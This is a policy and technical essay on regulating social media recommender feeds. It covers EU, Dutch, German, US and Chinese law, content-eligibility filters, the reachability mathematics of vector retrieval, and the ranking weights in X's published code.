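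Article 27(3) adds that a platform offering several options must let users select and change their preference at any time, through a control directly and easily accessible from the place where the ranking happens. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free decisions. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, relied on all three articles when it sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in September 2025. Both services offered a non-profiled feed but returned users to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved between sections.

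On 2 October 2025, four weeks before the Dutch parliamentary election, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom in a fast procedure that gives provisional orders. Fabbri (2026) describes the court's reasoning in *Ineffective by design*. The court reasoned that choosing a non-profiled feed takes a deliberate act, so the company cannot treat opening another section of the app as a decision to return to the profiled feed. Making people choose repeatedly wears them down, which the court considered contrary to the text of Article 27(3) and the ban on manipulative design. It also linked the choice of feed to the freedom to gather information, which matters particularly before an election.

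Meta had to preserve each Dutch user's choice across sections and sessions, and make the option easy to reach on the home pages and in the short-video sections that the court listed. Meta had argued that the order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that accepting both arguments would have left nothing to enforce.

On appeal, the dispute was mostly about urgency and money. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) records that Meta no longer contested the finding of a breach for the purposes of those proceedings, though it still disagreed and planned to contest it in a full trial. On 10 March 2026 the court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, at €100,000 for each day of non-compliance. It rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small "v" beside the words "For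 You" was too obscure, reasoning that users commonly recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. It also declined to consider whether Meta could remove useful functions from the non-profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had made no claim based on that complaint. A company might therefore offer a non-profiled feed that is accessible and lasting but still unpleasant to use.

Meta reported that it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. According to Fabbri, Meta has since asked the Dutch Supreme Court to review whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders remain in force for users in the Netherlands but do not oblige Meta to change its apps elsewhere. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, may reach a result that applies more widely, because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. On 5 May it announced in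 *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) that it would examine the same two services under Articles 25 and 27. Neither the Dutch orders nor the Irish investigations settle how many people will use such a feed or whether it serves them better.

### Systemic risks, and the case against TikTok's feed

Article 34 tells very large platforms to identify and assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The article groups the risks under these headings:

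- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being

The company must consider how the design of its recommender affects each risk, including the risk's severity and probability. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, such as testing and adapting the recommender. The company must also consider how these measures affect fundamental rights. Hiding all political posts to deal with election rumours, for example, would reduce one risk but create another. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against Meta, partly over its policy of demoting political content on Facebook and Instagram.

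The risk articles amount to an incomplete standard for the feed, because they do not set how much loss of expression a given harm to well-being would justify. The company first judges that trade-off in its own report, and independent auditors and the Commission then review its judgement.

The most direct test of these duties so far began on 6 November 2026, when the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's "For You" feed. It objects to what it calls the rabbit hole effect, in which the feed recommends more and more videos about a subject, such as sadness or body image, once a person shows interest in it. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system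 design. They also used internal company documents, but an official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

Deleting individual videos would not solve this problem, because it arises from the sequence of videos, and a single video about dieting may be harmless. TikTok already breaks up runs of similar videos with a technique it calls dispersion, but the Commission considers this ineffective. The Commission also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

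In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found that the evidence in TikTok's 2025 risk report did not match the danger. TikTok put repeated similar videos in a broad category of "online engagement risks", along with dangerous challenges and social comparison. It gave the category a single rating, medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion, the safeguard against repetition, deals with videos that break no rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether users still get five videos in a row on the same theme. TikTok also did not say how much repetition it tolerates, and it measured tools for users by how many people adopted them. Isola's criticism holds even if the harm is smaller than the Commission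 believes, because it is about whether TikTok's evidence shows that the safeguards work.

The Commission's preferred remedy is more open to dispute. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of implicit signals such as how long they watch. This would favor people's considered wishes over their immediate ones. It would help someone who lingers on sad videos without wanting more of them, but not a teenager who asks for dieting videos. The Commission has sensibly kept its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot tune their systems to pass, but this prevents outsiders from checking how common the harmful sequences are.

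The findings are not a decision, and TikTok may still respond to the evidence. Martin reports that officials described the findings as preparation for the proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026. The Act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. This would turn one disputed reading of a general duty into a specific rule, though only for children.

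### The other European cases

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, the European Commission had already objected to TikTok's combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and needed to change the basic design of the service. The findings against Facebook and Instagram in July were similar. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thought Meta should make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", a demand whose legal basis the article calls contestable.

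Meta can argue that Article 35 lets a company choose among effective measures and does not authorise the Commission to design its product. But a company whose measures have failed has a weaker case for choosing the next ones alone. "Less engagement-oriented" is also too vague as an engineering specification. A company could trivially satisfy it by reducing the weight on predicted replies, even if the feed remained just as absorbing.

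X received a €120 million fine on 5 December 2025 for deceptive design, a lack of advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers, according to IT-Online. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's measures to remedy the infringements, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The fine did not penalise X's ranking, and the question of its recommender remains open. The Commission began investigating the recommender in December 2023 and widened the investigation in January 2026 to include X's move to a Grok-based ranking system, according to Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

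At the same time, the Commission opened a case on Grok's functions within X, after people used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission raises the question of whether X should have submitted a risk assessment before introducing them. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. A ruling on which systems the assessment must cover would also matter for ranking, because X now uses Grok to label posts.

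| Service | Issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Risks from its recommender, including the Grok-based version | Investigation open since December 2023, widened in January 2026 |
| X | Researchers' access to data | Part of the €120 million fine; measures accepted in July 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design, including personalised ranking | Preliminary findings of February 2026 |
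| TikTok | Rabbit holes in the "For You" feed | Preliminary findings of November 2026 |
| TikTok | Manipulation of its recommender around elections | Proceedings open since December 2024 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including personalised ranking | Preliminary findings of July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Choice of a non-profiled feed | Dutch orders in force, review by the Supreme Court pending; Irish investigations open |

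No company had yet received a fine for how it ranks posts, but designers can already learn from the preliminary findings what the Commission is looking for.

Article 40 gives outsiders a way to test these claims. Regulators can order a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. Under a separate provision of the article, qualifying researchers should have access without undue delay to data that is already public on the platform. Public posts can show what people wrote, but researchers studying gatekeeping also need to know what the system showed and what it passed over, and much of that information exists only inside the company.

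### Protection for news publishers

The DSA treats a newspaper's post much like anyone else's. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, gives news organisations extra protection. Publishers can declare to a very large platform that they are editorially independent, subject to recognised editorial standards and responsible for reviewing any AI-generated material. The platform must then give such a publisher reasons and 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis, before it suspends its service to them or restricts the visibility of their content for breaking the platform's terms.

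Designers may therefore have to delay an automatic demotion. If a classifier labels a broadcaster's report from a war zone as too violent under the platform's terms, and the platform has accepted the broadcaster's declaration, it must normally wait until the reply period ends before restricting the report. The platform could restrict an ordinary user's post at once and explain the decision afterwards.

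The waiting period has broad exceptions for illegal content and for measures that a platform takes to protect minors or reduce systemic risks under the DSA. A company might therefore avoid the waiting period by presenting a demotion as risk reduction. The article also does not help a publisher whose stories rank low because the model predicts few clicks, since that ranking is not based on a breach of the terms. Opponents of special treatment for the media also object that a false report can spread widely in a day and that its publisher may have made a false declaration.

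Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, comes closer to regulating the ranking itself. Section 94 bars large intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, from discriminating against journalistic offerings whose visibility they strongly influence. A company discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria, for or against a particular offering, without an objective reason. It also discriminates if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder certain offerings, directly or indirectly.

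The first form would cover an owner who secretly halved the reach of one newspaper. The second could in principle cover an openly published formula that gives every publisher the same weights. If the formula weights predicted replies heavily, a newspaper whose readers quietly finish its long investigations will do worse than one that provokes quarrels. Whether this is unfair depends on the standard chosen. Normally only the affected publisher can complain, not the readers who never saw its investigations, though the regulator may act on its own in obvious cases.

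EU law may limit what Germany can enforce. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot impose general obligations on online services established in another member state. Google, Meta and TikTok had brought the case against Austria's communications regulator. All three companies, like X, have their European headquarters in Ireland. Germany can argue that protecting media diversity is a matter for its federal states, but the ruling gives the companies a serious defence.

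### Ranking as speech in the United States

American law starts from the freedom of the company. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop what supporters saw as the suppression of conservative opinions by large platforms. Texas barred platforms from reducing a post's visibility because of its viewpoint. Florida restricted the use of ranking algorithms on posts by or about political candidates, and barred platforms from demoting news organisations because of what they published. The rule on news organisations resembles European protection for the media, but it came from a different political camp.

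In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' rulings on both laws and sent the cases back because neither court had examined everything the laws covered, which might include private messages or payment services as well as feeds. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, nevertheless gave guidance about feeds such as Facebook's. She wrote that a company produces an expressive work when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards, as a newspaper does when it chooses which articles to print. A state may not interfere merely because it wants a better balance of opinions.

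The opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that an algorithm simply showing each person more of what they previously liked may not express any view of the company's. Kagan's argument is strongest where people have decided that some kinds of speech deserve less prominence, and is harder to apply to a neural network that a company has trained only to maximise viewing time.

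X's 2026 code shows why few feeds will fall entirely on one side of the distinction. Its model learns from users' behaviour, like the feeds whose status the Court left undecided, but employees still choose the weights and write the filters. A judge could reasonably treat the resulting feed as expression. But a company weakens its claim to be an editor when it advertises its feed as a reflection of what users want.

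Treating a feed as the company's own expression can also expose the company to lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter Nylah died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's "For You" feed had recommended a video of the challenge to her. In August 2024 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed part of the case to proceed. It reasoned that if TikTok's selection of videos is its own expression, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not protect that selection. The court indicated that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

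The step from *Moody* to this conclusion is disputable. An editor's selection can be expressive even when others wrote the articles, and choosing what to carry is part of publishing, which Section 230 protects. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 barred claims that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. A New York appeals court reached a similar result that July in a case about the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo. It added that if the recommendations counted as the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead. But the First Amendment doesn't automatically defeat every claim that a product was negligently designed.

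States have since focused on children. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that require a parent's consent before a platform can show a child an "addictive feed", which ranks posts using information about the user or their device. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block the main feed provisions of the California law as a whole, because whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about each service. It blocked a rule on displaying the number of likes. California's requirement that platforms determine users' ages is due to start in January 2027. These laws have a better chance in court than the Texas and Florida laws because they regulate the data a feed may use, not the viewpoints it should favour. The companies can still argue that personal data makes their selection worth reading.

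Compulsory disclosure is also open to legal challenge. In September 2024 X won an appeal against parts of a California law that would have made it report how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought these provisions probably forced the company to speak on contested subjects. An American version of Article 27 that required platforms to disclose only their main ranking signals would be less intrusive, but could still be challenged.

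### China's duty to promote

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022, and some of them resemble European rules. Companies must tell users that they are using such algorithms and publish the basic principles and main mechanisms. They must offer an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, and let users delete the interest tags the system has attached to them. They may not design models that lead users into addiction. The provisions also encourage companies to break up repetitive content, as TikTok's dispersion technique is supposed to do. In late 2024 regulators ran a campaign whose targets included "information cocoons", the Chinese term for something close to filter bubbles.

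The law differs in prescribing some of what people see. Companies must uphold "mainstream values" and display material that conforms to them in prominent places such as the first screen, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows. They must have mechanisms for human intervention, and they need a permit to recommend news. Services capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people must register their algorithms with the authorities.

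China therefore shows that a state can let users turn off personalised recommendations and still control what they see. The right to refuse profiling protects a person from a company's inferences, but it doesn't affect what the state bans or requires platforms to show everyone first. European risk reports are very different from official lists of approved values. But a legal duty to rank the "right" material higher would be similar to those lists, and supporters of public-interest ranking should ask who would control it after a change of government.

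### Conflicting demands, and what remains for the designer

A company can often satisfy incompatible rules by changing the feed from country to country. For example, Meta gave Dutch users a lasting choice of feed, and X's published code includes a filter for Brazilian elections. This makes it easier to comply with each country's law, but it also makes findings about one country's feed less useful elsewhere.

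TikTok faced a conflict between Chinese and US rules that it could not resolve with regional settings. In 2020 China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. In 2024 the US Congress required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business and barred the separated service from cooperating with ByteDance to operate a recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. China could therefore refuse to let ByteDance transfer the software, while US law prohibited sharing it. The joint venture that took over the American service in January 2026 plans to retrain the recommender on data from American users.

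European rules can also conflict with one another. During an election, a platform might want to rank established news organisations above anonymous accounts to reduce the risk from false reports. The German treaty would require it to publish its criteria and have an objective reason for choosing which organisations to favour. If it did not, a small newspaper left off the list could complain. The Commission might also ask whether the measure had harmed media pluralism. A clear rule that any publisher could satisfy would be easier to defend than a list of favoured titles, but dishonest publishers would try to satisfy it too.

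The law leaves much undecided about how a platform should rank the comparison of council candidates that only one in a hundred people clicked on. In the EU, the platform may rank it low for everyone who chooses the profiled feed, provided that it has assessed how such ranking affects elections and dealt with any serious risk. The newspaper has no right to a statement of reasons, because nobody accused it of breaking a rule. In the United States, the company may rank the article anywhere or leave it out. Neither legal system specifies how to weigh a voter's need for the article against predicted clicks.

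## Deciding what may be recommended at all

Predicted clicks matter only for posts that reach the ranking model, and hardly any do. X's help page *Our approach to recommendations* mentions more than 500 million posts a day. The code X released in August 2026 builds one person's feed by gathering a few thousand posts, selecting 50 and showing 35, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer traced the code with AI's help. The local newspaper's comparison of council candidates can therefore drop out before any model estimates how many people would click on it.

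A coverage gap exists when an item is not in the collection that the recommender draws on, for example because a newspaper has no account or has stopped posting. A platform can also create a gap by blocking content. Meta temporarily blocked news on Facebook in Australia in 2021 and banned it in Canada in 2023 (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*). After the Canadian ban, no change to the ranking weights could put a newspaper's article in a Canadian's feed. Anyone who studies only the posts on a platform will miss such gaps, so an auditor needs an outside list for comparison, such as a list of all the newspapers in a region.

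### Removal, ineligibility and demotion

A company that wants fewer people to see a post can remove it, make it ineligible for recommendation or demote it. The choice determines who can still find the post and whether a high score can get it recommended.

| Measure | Who can still see the post | Can a high score overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody | No |
| Ineligibility for recommendation | The author's followers and visitors to the author's profile | No |
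| Demotion | Anyone who scrolls far enough | Yes, if the score is high enough |

Suppose a post scores 20 for a certain reader and the next best post scores 9. If a demotion halves the first score, the post still ranks first. If the post is ineligible for recommendation and the reader does not follow its author, it will not appear even with a score of 200. X's software makes some eligibility decisions after ranking, but the score does not influence them. The software selects 15 more posts than it needs so that the feed is still full after some are removed.

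On its help page, X calls freedom of speech a fundamental right but adds that "freedom to have that speech amplified by X is not". Lazar similarly distinguishes silencing people from declining to help them reach an audience. The distinction matters less to someone whose readers nearly all come through recommendations. If an account has 40 followers, refusing to recommend its posts shrinks their audience almost as much as removing them would.

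X is more certain of some of its reasons for refusing to recommend a post than of others. Some concern what the post contains, such as hacked material without journalistic commentary or the promotion of weapons. X also withholds posts that automated systems flag as possibly breaking its rules, without human review, and acknowledges that the systems may be wrong. Other rules apply to whole accounts, including those that recently broke the rules or seem to send spam. An account rule is easy to apply and stops repeat offenders from trying again with slightly different wording, but it also withholds useful posts from those accounts, such as an accurate flood warning from someone who insulted another user last month.

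### Stricter rules for strangers' posts

X's visibility system can show a post, place it behind a warning or drop it. JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only when the viewer does not follow the author, so the system can drop a post for non-followers and still show it to followers.

The reason is that X tunes some of its spam classifiers for "high recall". Recall is the share of all spam that a classifier catches, and a high-recall classifier catches most spam but also flags more innocent posts. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are spam. A cautious setting might catch 400 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the 9,500 innocent posts. A high-recall setting might catch 475 and wrongly flag 475, so half of the posts it flags would be innocent. Compared with the cautious setting, it would stop 75 more spam posts and hide 380 more innocent ones, or about five for each extra spam post stopped.

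X accepts that exchange for strangers' posts because the viewer never asked to see them and can easily do without any one of them. Hiding a post from an account that the viewer chose to follow would override an explicit request. This argument is sensible for readers but leaves out authors. A wrong flag hurts a new account more than one with two million followers, because the new account has hardly any followers to fall back on. Dropping a post can also remove other people's replies to it from the feed.

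Eligibility can also vary with the viewer's location. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital read the August code and found that X's format for storing safety labels has fields for the countries, and even the individual viewers, to which a label applies. So a researcher in Dublin who sees a post in her feed cannot conclude that the system would recommend it in São Paulo.

### Meta's limits on political content

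Meta went further than X and made a whole subject ineligible. In February 2024 it announced that Instagram and its sister app Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow. The limit covered the main places where people discover new accounts, including Explore, Reels and Suggested Users, according to a statement by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, in Social Media Today. Users could opt back in through a setting, but The Markup (2024) described its release as quiet and reported that users were sharing tutorials on how to change it.

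Meta defined political content very broadly. The definition, quoted in Engadget's *Meta limits 'political' content recommendations on Instagram and Threads*, covered posts likely to touch on government, elections or social issues affecting "a group of people and/or society at large". A complaint about a flooded estate would probably count, as would a comparison of council candidates. Helberger's liberal recommender would give such posts extra prominence at election time, while Meta's default did roughly the reverse.

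Mosseri argued that users had not asked for a stranger's "hot take" on politics and that it was not the company's place to amplify one. The rule also spared Meta from choosing between left and right. But a rule can be neutral between viewpoints and still favour people who are already well known. A mayor with 50,000 followers could still reach them, while a tenant with 60 who wanted to challenge the mayor over the flooding lost the main way of finding more.

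The direct evidence on campaigners comes from Accountable Tech, a non-profit critical of social media companies. It collected weekly figures from five Instagram accounts with a combined 13.5 million followers, including those of Hillary Clinton and the LGBTQ group GLAAD. Average reach per post fell by about 65% over ten weeks, according to *Progressive Instagram accounts saw 65% less reach after Meta curbed political content* (Clanton, 2024). Meta replied that reach often fluctuates and that other factors might explain the decline.

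Five volunteers, all left-leaning, are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the study had no comparable accounts that were unaffected by the rule. If the rule was the only cause of the drop and followers saw as much as before, non-followers must previously have supplied about two-thirds of these accounts' reach, which Meta could check. The co-founder of @Feminist, one of the participating accounts, said that its average post reached about a million people, while a post about abortion reached about 300,000. That difference makes a general decline in the account's reach a less likely explanation, though posts on different subjects may differ in appeal regardless of the rule.

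The larger studies concern Facebook, where Meta mostly demoted political content rather than making it ineligible for recommendation. From 2021 it put less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, and it stopped recommending political groups. Talaga and colleagues analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 national news organisations in the United States. Average reactions per post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the publishers did not post less. Reactions to 21 pages outside news, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose by 78% over the same period, so a general decline in Facebook use is an unlikely cause of the fall. Reactions are only a stand-in for views, but the researchers checked them against view counts. Low-quality publishers lost the most during the decline and gained the most in the rebound of early 2025.

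Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, found that average views per post for re-elected Italian members of parliament fell from about 53,000 to 15,000, dropping 51% in September 2021 and a further 43% in January 2023. The first drop came about ten months before the date Meta had announced for applying the policy worldwide. The second came shortly after an election campaign, when interest in politicians might have fallen anyway. Pages that Giglietto classes as extremist lost a little reach per post but posted so much more that their total weekly reach rose. Demoting individual posts therefore does little to limit the total reach of a source that can post more.

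Meta reversed this policy in January 2025. *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, states that the company may again recommend political posts from accounts people do not follow, and that users can adjust how many they see. On Facebook, views of the Italian members' posts recovered to only 65% of their earlier level. *Facebook engagement has exploded for news publishers in 2025* (Nicholson, 2025) reports that engagement for a group of 50 news publishers in the first quarter of 2025 was three times that of a year before. A new American president took office in that quarter, so the policy change may not explain the whole increase.

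More engagement on Facebook does not necessarily bring readers to a publisher's own site, where it sells advertisements and subscriptions. *Meta’s Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs*, by Donnelly, reported that the extra traffic publishers had hoped for had not arrived. In May 2025, Maher's *Facebook Engagement Jumps for Media, But Monetization Is Elusive (for now)* described mixed signals. A publisher that had laid off its social media staff during the lean years would also have been slow to benefit.

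### Items that retrieval cannot reach

A recommendation system can exclude a post without anyone writing a rule against it. Candidate retrieval on X represents each post and viewer as a vector, or list of numbers, and keeps the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the viewer's. Some posts have vectors that can't produce the highest dot product for any viewer.

Take a map with two dimensions and four items: A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (0.2, 0.2). For a user at (*a*, *b*), the scores are *a* for A, *b* for B, −(*a* + *b*) for C and 0.2(*a* + *b*) for D. Three users would get these results:

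| Item | User at (1, 0) | User at (1, 1) | User at (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The user at (1, 1) lies in exactly the same direction as D, yet A and B both beat it. The cause is that D is a mixture of the other items:

0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, −1) = (0.2, 0.2)

D's score for any user is therefore 0.4 times A's score plus 0.4 times B's plus 0.2 times C's. These weights add up to 1, so D's score is a weighted average of the other three and can't be higher than the highest of them. This means D can never rank first alone, whatever the user's tastes. It could tie for first only if A, B and C all had the same score, which happens only for a user at (0, 0).

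Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) proved the general version in *Recommendations and User Agency*. If a rubber band were stretched around all the items on the map, only the items at its corners could come first in a system of this type that recommends one item at a time. D lies inside the triangle formed by the others, so it can never come first. In a list of two, D would be available because it comes second for the users at (1, 0) and (−1, −1). Real feeds retrieve hundreds of candidates, which helps, but they also choose among far more items.

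D's problem comes partly from its short vector. If engineers rescaled all the vectors to the same length, D would move to about (0.71, 0.71) and come first for the user at (1, 1). Rescaling puts every item on a circle, where each distinct position is a corner. But an item might still come first for so few possible users that no actual user is among them.

Dean and colleagues call an item reachable for a user if some permitted change in that user's ratings would cause the system to recommend it. They measure availability, which is the share of items that at least one possible user can reach, and recourse, which is the share of unseen items that a particular user can reach. Both measures distinguish impossible recommendations from unlikely ones, which an accuracy test does not do because it measures only how well the model predicts ratings people have already given.

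They tested the idea on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the MovieLens website. With 16 dimensions, they could confirm that about 60% of the films were available to people who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 dimensions, the figure was about 99%. The true shares may be higher, because they tested each film only with a user at the film's own position. The films they could not confirm tended to have fewer and lower ratings, so the barrier adds to popularity bias, recommenders' tendency to favour what is already popular. If the system never recommends a film, few people rate it, and the next version of the model has no better information about it.

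Extra dimensions help people with many ratings more than people with few. If all items are available, a person can in principle reach any of them by changing as many sufficiently different ratings as the model has dimensions. In a model with 256 dimensions, someone with 300 ratings might be able to do this, but someone with three could not. When users could only react to five newly recommended films, the smaller models gave them more recourse. Users also had slightly more recourse when the five films were random than when they were the ones with the highest predicted ratings. A feed containing only the items a person is predicted to like most therefore gives them fewer ways to show that their interests lie elsewhere.

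X's retrieval uses a person's recent behaviour as well as a longer-term profile, so reacting to different posts should bring in different candidates. But people can react only to posts they come across, so the resident who has never seen a post about the council gives the system no sign that the subject interests her, unless she searches for it or follows the newspaper.

### New accounts and small languages

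A new author has no record of readers' reactions and may get no chance to build one. X's August code contains a partial remedy. According to JOPR, it can pick one post with fewer than 1,000 views from the candidates whose authors have fewer than 1,000 followers, and raise that post's score to about that of the posts in fifteenth or sixteenth place. This gives small accounts as a group a chance at one of the 35 places. But the post must already be a candidate, so the remedy doesn't help authors whose posts retrieval has missed.

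A trial must also give a post enough views to measure its appeal. Suppose 6% of viewers click on an average post. The chance that such a post gets no clicks from its first ten viewers is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. After 100 viewers, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A platform that drops posts with no clicks after ten views will discard many good ones, but giving 100 views to each of a million new posts uses 100 million recommendation slots that other authors also want.

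Caution towards new accounts is reasonable, since spammers who lose one account can open another. X lets users switch off notifications from new accounts. But small authors get less protection from spam. onyxdigital found that one of X's checks for coordinated spam skips replies to people with fewer than 1,000 followers, because spam there would reach few readers. This is a reasonable way to save computing, but authors trying to build an audience may get many replies advertising fake investments.

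People who write in a minority language can face the newcomer's problem permanently. Retrieval learns from reactions, and only people who read the language are likely to react. Many of them also read a more widely spoken language. A woman in eastern Germany, for example, might read both German and Sorbian, a Slavic language with few speakers. Most posts she sees are in German, so most of her reactions are to German posts, and the system groups her with German readers. It then retrieves even fewer Sorbian posts for her, and her lack of reactions to Sorbian posts looks like a lack of interest.

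Filters can add to the difficulty for small languages. X's 2026 source code attaches a language code to each candidate post, which could help match posts to readers, but a wrong code could send a post to people who cannot read it. A spam classifier trained mainly on large languages may also misread ordinary phrases in a small one. If it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate posts in German and 5% in Sorbian, Sorbian authors lose five times as large a share of their legitimate posts under the same written rule. An overall error rate would hardly reveal this, because Sorbian posts make up so little of the total.

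A designer can ask people which languages they read and retrieve some candidates in each, even when there are few past reactions. Someone who speaks the language has to label enough posts to measure the filters' errors and choose a suitable threshold. Both measures cost more per reader than they would for German. If everyone has a claim to an equal opportunity to learn what they need, as Kurtulmus argues, that expense does not justify leaving a Sorbian village without its flood warnings.

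### How tight to make the gate

A filter that decides what may be recommended can let spam through or block useful posts, and users tend to complain only about the spam. Recipients see it and some report it, but the people who would have wanted a blocked post don't know it existed. A company that adjusts its filters in response to complaints will therefore tend to keep tightening them, even if wrongly blocked posts already do more harm than the spam that gets through.

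One warning sign is a large number of posts that nobody but the author has seen. The total alone means little, since many of these posts will be spam or only a few minutes old. Comparing similar groups is more useful, for example posts of the same age in German and Sorbian, or posts by new and established accounts with no record of violations. If 5% of one group and 40% of the other have no views, the designer should find out at which stage the second group's posts drop out.

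Successful appeals are another sign of wrong decisions, but a success rate is easy to misread. Suppose X makes 1,000 posts ineligible, 20 authors appeal and ten win. At least ten decisions were wrong. The true number could be close to ten if only authors with a strong case appealed, or several hundred if most authors never found out that their posts were ineligible.

According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X introduced a tool in August 2026 that lets people download a file showing whether their account or posts have received labels that limit visibility. Only people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can use it. Some demotions may also happen without a label. onyxdigital found that in one part of the spam code, government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score are exempt from a label but can still receive a reply-ranking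 score of zero. Those authors could not learn from the labels that they had a demotion to appeal against.

Once designers have a fair idea of the errors, they still have to decide which kind is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful, *H* the harm done by letting a harmful post through and *L* the loss from blocking a good one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

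If letting spam through is five times as bad as blocking an innocent post, the designer should block anything with more than a one-in-six chance of being spam. If blocking an innocent post is four times as bad as letting spam through, perhaps because the reader follows the author, the threshold rises to 80%. This reasoning supports separate rules for strangers and followed accounts. It also counts against a single threshold for all strangers' posts, because losing a joke hardly matters, but losing the only warning about a contaminated well could make people ill.

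The threshold is only as good as the estimate of *p*, and a company can't check that estimate if it looks only at posts it has allowed. It can have reviewers examine a random sample of blocked posts, with extra samples for languages with few users and for new accounts. For low-risk categories such as suspected spam, it can also let a small random share through and see how people respond. X's label format has a field that links a label to an experiment. For posts that might contain instructions for making a weapon, reviewers can check the estimate without releasing any of them.

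## Setting the signals and weights of the ranking

For each post that passes retrieval and the early filters, X's model predicts how likely the viewer is to take various actions. The post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities. The model learns to predict them from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. If X wanted its feed to meet a particular standard, employees would have to translate that standard into numbers, including these weights.

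### The weights in X's code

Most of the figures below come from Antipov's reading of the August 2026 release. The weight for viewing time comes from JOPR, whose figures for likes, replies, copied links and reports match Antipov's.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Sending it in a private message | 5 |
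| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing it in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

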